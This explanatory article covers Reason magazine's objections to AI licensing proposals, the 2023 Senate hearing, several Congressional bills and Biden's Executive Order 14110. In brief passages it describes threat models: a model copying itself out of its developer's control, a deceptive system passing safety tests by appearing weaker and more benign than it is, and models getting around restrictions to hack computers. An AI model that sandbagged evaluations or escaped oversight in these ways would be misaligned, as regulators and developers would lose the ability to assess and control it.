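# Reason's criticism of AI licensing proposals and federal AI regulation

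## Altman's proposed licensing agency and Reason's comparison with drug and nuclear regulation

Reason is an American libertarian magazine, founded in 1968, that covers politics, technology and culture. Its publisher, the Reason Foundation, is a nonprofit founded in 1978 that also does public policy research and lists individual liberty, free markets and the rule of law as its principles. Since May 2023, the magazine's writers have argued against proposals that would require AI developers to get federal permission before building or releasing powerful models. These writers include staff and outside contributors, and their articles are distinct from the policy papers by the foundation's researchers.

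Much of the dispute is about what kind of rule Congress should write. Under licensing, a developer needs permission from the government, which can later withdraw it, before building or releasing a model. A company with a new medical chatbot, for example, would have to keep it off the market until an official approved it. Under liability, the company could sell the chatbot at once but would have to pay if its advice injured someone. Under a disclosure rule, the company could also sell it at once and would only have to provide information, such as test results showing its error rates or a description of its training data. Critics of disclosure rules fear that reporting to an agency can grow into asking for its approval.

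### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee called three witnesses to discuss how Congress should regulate AI. They were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and persistent critic of the industry's claims; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

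Altman described his plan most plainly when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. He proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards that would require a model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Finally, he proposed mandatory independent audits, so that outside experts, as well as the company and the agency, could judge whether a model met the standards.

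Altman made a looser proposal in his prepared statement, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces. He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. Registration is much milder than licensing because a developer has to tell the government what it is doing but doesn't need permission to continue.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest option was a compute threshold, which would apply the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He thought that amount would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offhand suggested two capabilities, manipulating people's beliefs and helping create novel biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would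 work under lighter rules. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected in the future, not for what models could do in 2023.

The nuclear comparison came from the senators. Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes. Peter Welch made the same comparison near the end of the hearing, saying that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy."

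Marcus proposed a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any system reached about 100 million people. The developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would examine it. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them, though he warned in passing that large firms might capture such an agency and use it to keep small ones out.

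Montgomery initially disagreed with both men about the agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Her written statement compares AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules depend on which is being built. She pointed out that a company is already responsible for discrimination in lending or hiring, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under questioning, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence and that she could imagine a specialised agency.

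Senator Josh Hawley argued for liability, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and proposed a federal right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, including on wholesale misinformation. He did not want to rule out lawsuits or to rely on them alone.

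The law firm Pillsbury lists Graham, Welch, Richard Durbin and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a new agency. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was warier. He told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" any regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise, and he counted the FDA among the agencies with more failures than successes.

### Reason's reply

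Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, responded the same day in a short article, *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, calling the agency "a terrible idea". He starts by examining how drug and nuclear regulators, which senators and witnesses had praised as models, have affected their own industries.

Bailey argues that the NRC has nearly regulated nuclear power out of existence, and that because the country burned other fuels instead, there were more deaths from pollution and accidents, and more greenhouse gas emissions, than there might otherwise have been. He also blames the FDA for the 12 to 15 years a new drug takes to get from the laboratory to patients, and says slow approval kills more people than approving drugs quickly and withdrawing the bad ones. He extends Montgomery's point about existing law to medicine, saying that patients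 could sue the company that built an AI system if it gave bad treatment advice. He concludes that an AI agency like the NRC or FDA would probably deny people large benefits while providing "precious little extra safety".

The article's headline attributes the FDA comparison to Altman, but the hearing record shows that Marcus made it. The article also quotes Altman as saying that the "NRC is a great analogy", but in the record he was answering Welch's remark about licences and independent testing and did not name the commission. Someone can think reactors should need licences without approving of everything the NRC has done since 1975. Still, Altman accepted the comparison, so it is fair to ask how that kind of regulation has worked out.

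In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI* (2024), Reason's editor in chief, Katherine Mangu-Ward, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, based on the limits of expert knowledge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company went through three chief executives in quick succession before he returned. Mangu-Ward takes the episode as evidence that the best-informed people in the field disagreed deeply about how much AI matters, how fast to proceed and who should be in charge. She asks why politicians would see the way forward before these experts do. She quotes Altman's own advice that nobody should trust one company or one person with the technology, and extends it to politicians.

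That is a decent argument against detailed rules written in advance, but a weaker one against any check before release. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, that is no more a reason to release it than to withhold it. The developer does not know either, and someone still has to decide. Mangu-Ward would leave that decision to the people who build the models, who in her view at least spend a lot of time asking whether they should.

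### How well the comparison fits

Developing a new drug and getting it approved is commonly said to take 12 to 15 years. Most of that time goes to laboratory work, animal studies and three phases of human trials, while the FDA's own review takes about a year. The agency spends roughly two months checking that an application is complete, then aims to decide within about ten months for a standard application or six for a priority one.

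The FDA may still be responsible for some of the delay, since companies run those trials partly because they cannot sell the drug without them. But a careful company would run some of them anyway, and most candidate drugs fail along the way for reasons unrelated to paperwork. Bailey's argument depends on the gap between the actual timeline and the one companies would follow without the agency. The article does not estimate that gap, which is surely more than one year and less than 12.

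The nuclear claim has the same difficulty. American reactors became far more expensive partly because safety rules grew stricter, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. High interest rates, slower growth in demand for electricity after 1973, and the habit of building nearly every plant to its own design also raised costs. More recent projects show how hard it is to separate these causes. In 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina. The owners of Summer abandoned theirs half-built in 2017, and Vogtle's came into service about seven years late at more than twice the original estimate. These problems arose after licensing, though a defender of Bailey could reasonably reply that the commission's rules keep raising costs during construction, through special standards for parts and approvals for design changes.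 Bailey's point about the harm of burning coal instead is well supported, because coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, but it is much less clear how many of those deaths can be attributed to the regulator.

For AI, the relevant delay is the time a licence would add to the testing a developer already does. OpenAI said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, so a review running alongside that work might add little. AI companies, though, replace their best models within months. A ten-month wait is a modest addition to a 12-year drug programme, but it could outlast the period in which an AI model is worth releasing. In this respect, AI looks like a worse candidate for drug-style review than drugs are, which supports Bailey's argument.

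### Two kinds of error

The argument about drugs rests on comparing a regulator's mistake of holding back a good product with its mistake of letting through a bad one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that the delay harmed them, so officials always have a reason to be too slow. This is an old criticism of the FDA, and a simple calculation shows how strong it is.

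In an invented example, a product would save 1,000 lives a year, but review delays it by two years, so 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. Releasing it without the delay carries a 10% chance of a defect that kills 500 people before the maker withdraws the product, or 50 expected deaths. The delay therefore causes 40 times as many expected deaths as early release. Even if that ratio were ten times too high, the regulator should still allow early release.

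If delay still causes 2,000 deaths but early release carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, early release causes 5,000 deaths in expectation. Delay is then the better choice, even though the disaster is 20 times less likely than the defect was. The two options break even when the probability of disaster is 0.2%, or one in 500. Nobody can measure the risk from a new kind of AI system precisely enough to say with confidence whether it is above or below that level.

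There is one more term to add, and it works in Reason's favour. The calculation so far assumes that review catches every danger. Write *c* for the share of the risk that review actually removes, *p* for the probability of disaster, *H* for the deaths it would cause, *t* for the years of delay and *b* for the lives that the product saves each year. Licensing then saves lives on balance only if

*c* × *p* × *H* > *t* × *b*

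With the numbers above, *c* must be more than 0.4. An agency that removed only a third of the risk would prevent about 1,670 deaths in expectation but cause 2,000.

Bailey's closing claim about "precious little extra safety" matters more than anything in the article about the drawbacks of delay, but it gets the least support. The article supports it by noting that existing law already covers many harms. A better reason appeared that same week outside the libertarian press. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, in the AI policy newsletter Understanding AI, noted that people who worry about superintelligent AI expect such systems to be good at deception. Such a system might pass its tests by appearing weaker and more benign than it is, which a drug in a trial cannot do. The newsletter piece also said that hardly anyone had worked out how Altman's scheme would operate, and suggested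 waiting a year or two before passing a major law.

Safety advocates reply that some AI mistakes can't be undone. In comparing quick and slow approval, Bailey assumes that a bad drug can be withdrawn, which is usually true because the maker can recall the pills and doctors can stop prescribing them. Some AI products can be withdrawn too. A developer can take a model offline in an afternoon if it runs only on the developer's servers, and Marcus mentioned two systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, that were withdrawn after they misbehaved. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and run it, so the model can't be recalled. Neither can an engineered disease that a model helped someone make, or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Altman was therefore sensible to use self-copying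 as his example for a licensing test.

Liability also works poorly in these cases, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay. Marcus argued to the senators for acting before harm occurs, which he compared to closing the barn doors before the horses leave. He would have allowed release to a million people, or even 10 million, and asked for outside review before release to 100 million. This would reduce the harm from delay in the calculation above, because many people would get the benefits during the review. Staged release would not help with published weights, since one download is enough to get around the limit.

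The 0.5% in the example may not be realistic for any actual model. Someone who puts the chance of mass death at one in a million should side with Bailey, and most of what AI products do, in 2023 or since, looks far more like the first version of the example than the second. With his threshold, Altman tried to limit licensing to systems for which the second version might be true. There is also a reasonable worry that an agency could not keep the threshold there.

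### What became of the proposal

According to Pillsbury, in the week after the hearing Senators Michael Bennet and Welch reintroduced a bill for a commission to oversee digital platforms, and OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect and audit AI systems above a capability threshold. Neither proposal led to a federal licence for AI models, and Congress did not create the agency Altman had proposed.

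When Altman next testified before Congress, on 8 May 2025, at a hearing about competition with China, his public position had changed. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and barely mentioned AI safety, a subject he had raised dozens of times two years before. Asked about a European-style system in which developers need the government's prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who favours stronger safety rules, reports that Altman did not think the industry needed the government's standards institute to set AI standards, though he allowed that it could be helpful. He still thought that "some policy is good", but said that as he learned more about how the world works he had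 become more afraid of policy going too far.

This position on prior approval is close to what Reason had argued since 2023. But it is not strong evidence for the magazine's case, because Altman did not appeal to the record of the FDA or the NRC, and a chief executive's view of whether his own company should need a licence is poor evidence in either direction. Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood of the room. Altman's reason was also not new. When Welch asked in 2023 what might go wrong with an AI agency, the first danger Altman named was that it would slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster.

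## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the argument that licensing protects large companies

In September 2023, four months after Altman testified before the subcommittee they led, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for licensing AI developers. Hawley was an unlikely sponsor because in May he had preferred lawsuits to an agency that the industry might come to control. Reason raised a similar objection to the plan, arguing that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

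### What the senators proposed

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, is an outline rather than a bill. It has five parts:

- a licensing system, with an independent oversight body to run it
- liability for AI companies whose systems cause harm, enforced by the oversight body and by private lawsuits
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries
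- disclosure of a model's training data, accuracy and limitations, with a public database of serious incidents
- protections for consumers and children, including notice when AI makes a decision about someone and a right to human review

The framework would require licences for developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. These developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and would report on AI's economic effects, including its effects on jobs. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns" (the revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator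 and the companies it regulates).

The senators left open most of what would determine how burdensome a licence is. They set no compute threshold, no exemption for small firms and no deadline for decisions. They also did not specify whether a company would need one licence or a new one for each model, or on what grounds the licensing body could refuse one.

Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* appeared on 18 September 2023, when the magazine expected the senators to introduce a bill. It describes a bureaucracy that would keep high-risk models off the market unless they had a "license to deploy". That phrase is not in the framework, but the description is fair enough, because a licence means little if the regulator can't refuse it. The article also refers to "a license for using AI", which is misleading because the duty to get a licence falls on developers. A shop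 that used GPT-4 for customer service would not need one. The article leaves out the framework's rules against regulatory capture, although capture is the article's main complaint.

### How a licence could favour incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or its largest firms shape regulation to their own advantage. Reason's argument that licensing would lead to regulatory capture combines several claims, some stronger than others.

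The most secure argument is about cost. An applicant needs lawyers, engineers to run and document tests, and staff to deal with officials, and much of that work costs about the same whatever the applicant's size. An established company can spread the expense over far more sales. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. He said that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, and that this "might be harder for a smaller company getting started". Nick Gillespie, Reason's editor at large, recalled the remark in *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* in June 2026.

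Gillespie recounts how Zuckerberg and then Apple CEO Tim Cook dropped their resistance to regulation that year as Congress moved towards it. He sees self-interest in AI regulation too, although the article's subtitle acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may dislike the federal controls they now face. Zuckerberg's remark is useful evidence because he had little to gain by pointing out the advantage. But it concerns only the cost of following rules and doesn't show that Facebook would have written them.

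Reason's claim that large companies would influence the requirements needs separate evidence. Some comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much tougher regulation of the industry. It notes that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped set numerous safety validation standards at the British and American AI safety institutes. Those standards were voluntary, and a regulator that refused all such help would probably write worse rules. Still, the framework's conflict-of-interest rules would only restrain officials who own shares in a company such as OpenAI or hope to work there, so they would not help a start-up that can't spare anyone for a consultation when its largest competitor sends 20 people.

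If compliance is expensive and incumbents help write the rules, new firms may stay out of the market. Reason calls this barrier a "moat". Its size depends heavily on which half of the framework applies. Training costs already keep nearly everyone out of the market for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a company able to build a rival could almost certainly afford to comply as well. But a handful of engineers can build a facial recognition product with freely available software, and under the framework they would need a licence just as a giant company would. The argument that licensing protects large companies is therefore much stronger for these specialised products than for frontier models, though most of the public debate has been about frontier models.

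Reason also suggests that start-ups might sell themselves to incumbents rather than bear the cost of compliance. AI start-ups have already made similar deals without a licensing law. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and Google hired Character.AI's founders, and each also paid for rights to the start-up's technology. The expense of training competitive models is enough to explain both deals. A licence would add to that financial pressure, but probably not by much for companies developing the most advanced models.

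Finally, because AI is a general-purpose technology, Reason fears that an AI regulator could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy. That would be a problem even if the regulator were honest. It also makes regulatory capture more valuable, because a company with influence over one agency would gain influence over medicine, banking and education. IBM's proposal to regulate uses instead of models would avoid that concentration of power, but it would leave nobody responsible for dangers that come from the model itself.

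### What an exemption for small firms would change

A fixed licensing cost would take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. If a licence cost every developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the licence. A company with $10 million would spend 50%, and would probably have to close or sell.

Congress could then exempt developers with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. From January 2027, that act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence. With the exemption, the small company in the example would pay nothing. The heaviest burden would fall on a company just above the threshold, which would pay 1% of its revenue. That is still 100 times the giant's share, but it is unlikely to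 put anyone out of business. The exemption would also give a start-up a reason to stay independent, because it would lose the exemption if an incumbent bought it.

Part of Reason's argument still holds. A company with $600 million in revenue might overtake the leaders, who would still have a motive to shape the rules against it. Licensing may also delay products, which does more damage to a company waiting to sell its only product than to one with a dozen others on sale.

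A revenue exemption also creates a problem for safety advocates, because it would exempt a laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a very powerful model before it has anything to sell. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory, but it would also bring back a fixed cost for a challenger with no revenue. That seems acceptable if licensing is worth having at all, since anyone who can fund a training run of that size can probably find another $5 million.

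### Evidence from Europe

Reason blames Europe's heavier regulation for the absence of European firms among the largest internet companies. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued for light regulation of technology, went further, telling a House committee that Europe "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". Comparing two continents can't establish that regulation was the cause, because Europe also has less venture capital and many national markets and languages. American companies also led in search, online retail and social media well before the European Union's strictest privacy law took effect.

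Studies of that law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), are more informative because economists could compare the market before and after enforcement began in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google's and Facebook's services gained relative share. Overall, the effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

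Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues found a larger effect on entry in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019, they estimated that the law caused the exit of about a third of available apps. In the following quarters, the number of new apps fell by half.

These results support the claims about cost and entry. They also make the motives of people like Altman less important, because regulation can favour large companies even if no one has captured it. Google and Facebook did not ask for the GDPR, but their position relative to smaller rivals improved after it took effect.

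It is harder to judge how far this applies to AI. A modest legal burden can make many cheap apps not worth keeping, but not a model that costs $100 million. The GDPR also applies to companies of almost every size and requires no licence. But one of its effects might carry over to AI licensing even if small developers were exempt. If websites kept the largest suppliers because they seemed legally safer, a hospital might likewise prefer an AI developer with a federal licence to one too small to need it.

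### Whether a company's support for a rule counts against it

Reason argues that licensing would increase concentration in the technology industry, and finds it ironic that Blumenthal and Hawley, two prominent critics of that concentration, proposed it. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules show that the senators shared this concern, so the disagreement is about whether such safeguards work.

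The magazine also treats support from OpenAI and Microsoft as a warning sign. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argues more generally that "skepticism is warranted" whenever the head of an incumbent firm asks for more regulation, and applies this to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is a sensible reason to read the proposal carefully but a weak reason to reject it, because a company can profit from a good rule. Airlines, for example, benefit from strict safety standards, which make people willing to fly and also keep out competitors that want to spend less.

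The large developers don't agree on regulation either. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI and Anthropic at first took opposite sides on a California safety bill, which OpenAI supported only once it was clearly going to pass, and that they later favoured competing bills in Illinois. If safety rules reliably protected incumbents, it would be odd for one of the two leading incumbents to resist them. Reason could reply that each company wants the version that suits it best. That may well be true, but then the only way to tell whether a bill protects incumbents is to look at what it would do.

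### The Energy Department bill of 2025

The framework never became law. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Its compute threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude all but the largest developers. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect, which partly addresses the fear that officials would quietly extend the rules to smaller firms.

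Developers above the threshold would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. They could not release the model, including as open source, until they complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would offer tests, including attacks by red teams, which try to break a system to find its weaknesses. The secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days of enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

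Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* says that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval". The bill contains no separate approval step, and a developer that took part and supplied what the department asked for could release a model that had performed badly. The article also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point". His description is better supported, because the department could delay a release by asking for more material, and the bill does not limit how long it could do so.

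In Reason's May 2026 issue, *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, by Jack Nicastro, stretches the bill's text further. It says that the department "would be allowed to nationalize" a model if it thought certain dangers likely enough. The bill would only have the department develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", and would not give it the power to take over a company. It is reasonable to be alarmed that senators want the option studied, but that is a different complaint from the one the article makes.

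Hawley justified the bill by saying that Congress must not let American jobs "take a back seat to AI". Reason replied that fears of imminent job losses were overblown and that time spent on compliance would weaken the country's lead over its rivals. The bill itself has the more modest aim of giving Congress test results before it decides how to regulate. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. Congress has not passed it, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a broader bill that includes nearly the same programme as one of its titles, according to her office.

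In the same week, Hawley and Senator Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue when AI products harm them. Reason opposed it too. In 2023, Bailey had cited lawsuits as a reason an agency was unnecessary, but he was relying on existing law. Nicastro objects that the new bill would make developers liable when users misuse their products, and compares this with suing a gun manufacturer over a murder. The magazine's writers prefer liability to licensing, but they want much less liability than Hawley does.

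### The Sanders–Casar bill of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes much further than either Blumenthal–Hawley plan. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the act would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the 2025 bill's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

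After the pause, the bill would set up a full licensing system, under which developers of advanced AI would need a federal charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

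The sponsors argue that the industry's own leaders admit they may lose control of what they are building. Sanders compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and said that the country could not let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Sanders is also making an argument about capture, but he reaches the opposite conclusion from Reason because he thinks companies have most influence when the government stays out. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

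Reason mainly criticizes this bill's drafting. In a Reason article of 19 November 2026, Del Schlangen examines the bill's ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

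Schlangen points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list of traits. By their account, the bill would outlaw current frontier models. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but neither remark addresses this point. The ban on possession is especially broad, since it appears to cover anyone who keeps a copy of a published model with one of these traits.

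Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a manager who approved a training run knowing the model might have a listed trait could be committing a crime. Covering recklessness is reasonable in principle, because hardly anyone would build an uncontrollable system on purpose, and a law against only intentional violations would miss the danger the sponsors have in mind. But a penalty for recklessness is fair only if people can tell what they must avoid, and "could lead to" superintelligence is too vague for that.

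People who want stronger regulation also have doubts about the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats the call for an AI agency that he made to the Senate in 2023. He says a temporary pause may be necessary but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill has not become law, and its chances in a Republican Congress were poor from the start. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought this bill might win some Republican votes. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

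## Biden's Executive Order 14110

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework needed Congress's approval to take effect, but President Biden could direct federal agencies under his existing powers. He did so on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110. Ronald Bailey attacked the order in Reason the next day and predicted several consequences.

### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists mostly of tasks for government departments. Its main demand on companies was a duty to report to the Commerce Department, which fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A developer can't always tell in advance whether a model will fit that definition, so the order set provisional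 thresholds for reporting:

- a model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train
- a model that learns mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA, and takes more than 10^23 operations
- a computing cluster, in one data centre, that can perform 10^20 operations a second

At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. It would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, which would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each.

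A developer above the threshold had to tell Commerce what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. It also had to report its red-teaming results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, developers had to report any red-teaming they had already done related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

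NIST's guidance was voluntary. The section on watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, required Commerce to study ways of labelling and detecting such content. It led only to guidance, including on how agencies should label what they publish, and put no duty on companies. But Commerce also had to propose rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' computers.

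The order did not let the government block a release, so a developer could report alarming test results and publish the model the next day. In its summary of the order, reproduced in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), the White House promised that the measures would ensure AI systems were safe "before companies make them public", but a duty to report cannot ensure that.

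### Emergency powers and central planning

In Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, Bailey writes that the order "amounts to federal central planning for artificial intelligence". He points to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. His colleague Eric Boehm had already called that law "a license for central planning".

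Some of the act's powers fit that description. The president can make companies fill government orders ahead of all others, and can direct where scarce materials go. Biden used a much narrower section, which doesn't require a declared emergency. It lets the president demand information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The cloud rules did rely on a declared emergency, one over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015, but Bailey does not mention those rules.

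Under the order, each company still decided for itself what to make, so this was not central planning. The best support for Bailey came later, when the Commerce Department explained in a Federal Register notice (2024) that the reports would help it judge whether to "support the development of specific types of models". That is industrial policy, and a libertarian can reasonably object to it, but it is very different from a power to stop companies from developing models.

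### Duplicate tests and small companies

Bailey correctly notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already red-teaming their models. The order drew on this work, calling first for the results of tests that companies had already run. This weakens his complaint about cost, because if the testing happens anyway, the extra expense is mostly in writing up the results.

*Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an allied think tank, raises a better objection, which is that having to share test results "could discourage tech companies from doing more testing", since a company that looks for fewer dangers has fewer to report. The effect was probably small, because the leading developers had other reasons to keep testing, including voluntary commitments made to the White House before the order. Nobody outside the government can check this, because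 the Commerce Department treated the reports as confidential.

Bailey also predicted that the cost of compliance would drive out smaller competitors. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time; if only five did, each would spend 1,000 hours. Either amount would be negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

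The Federal Register notice estimates that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It adds that no models then in use, or virtually none, had reached the general threshold. Researchers tracking the order at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) noted that Commerce had not named the companies.

Commerce's estimate may leave out biological models, for which it planned a separate survey. At least one start-up seems to have crossed the order's threshold for these models. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, whose founders came from Meta, announced a protein model that had taken about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. The company had raised $142 million and still released the model, so the order does not seem to have driven it out of the market.

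The worry about small developers is more serious in the long run. Wolfe (2023), in *Safety First*, Reason's newsletter of 1 November, quotes the investor Paul Graham, who feared the order would lead to the government regulating private individuals' computing. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $3 billion cluster would cost about $3 million after 20 years, and many ordinary businesses could own one. The order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but did not require it to raise them.

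The largest companies' lobbyists did not welcome the order either. Bailey quotes Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group, who said the order meant AI investment could be shut down "at the whims of government bureaucrats". The Washington Times (2023) reports that NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, so its opposition fits poorly with the idea that the order favored them. But the reporting section does not support Szabo's warning, because it gave officials no power to shut anything down.

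### What the government had done by January 2025

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that these companies now had to share their safety test results. Stanford HAI rated the task as still in progress, partly because full implementation required continuously collecting and evaluating reports.

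In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to create a permanent reporting system. Each quarter, companies would report any large training run planned for the next six months, and they would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The rule was still a proposal that November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Commerce had not finalized this rule or the cloud rules when Biden left office. NIST had published guidance on the risks of generative AI, but its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models was still a draft.

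Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda to be cancelled, and requires two of the president's advisers to review what agencies had done under them.

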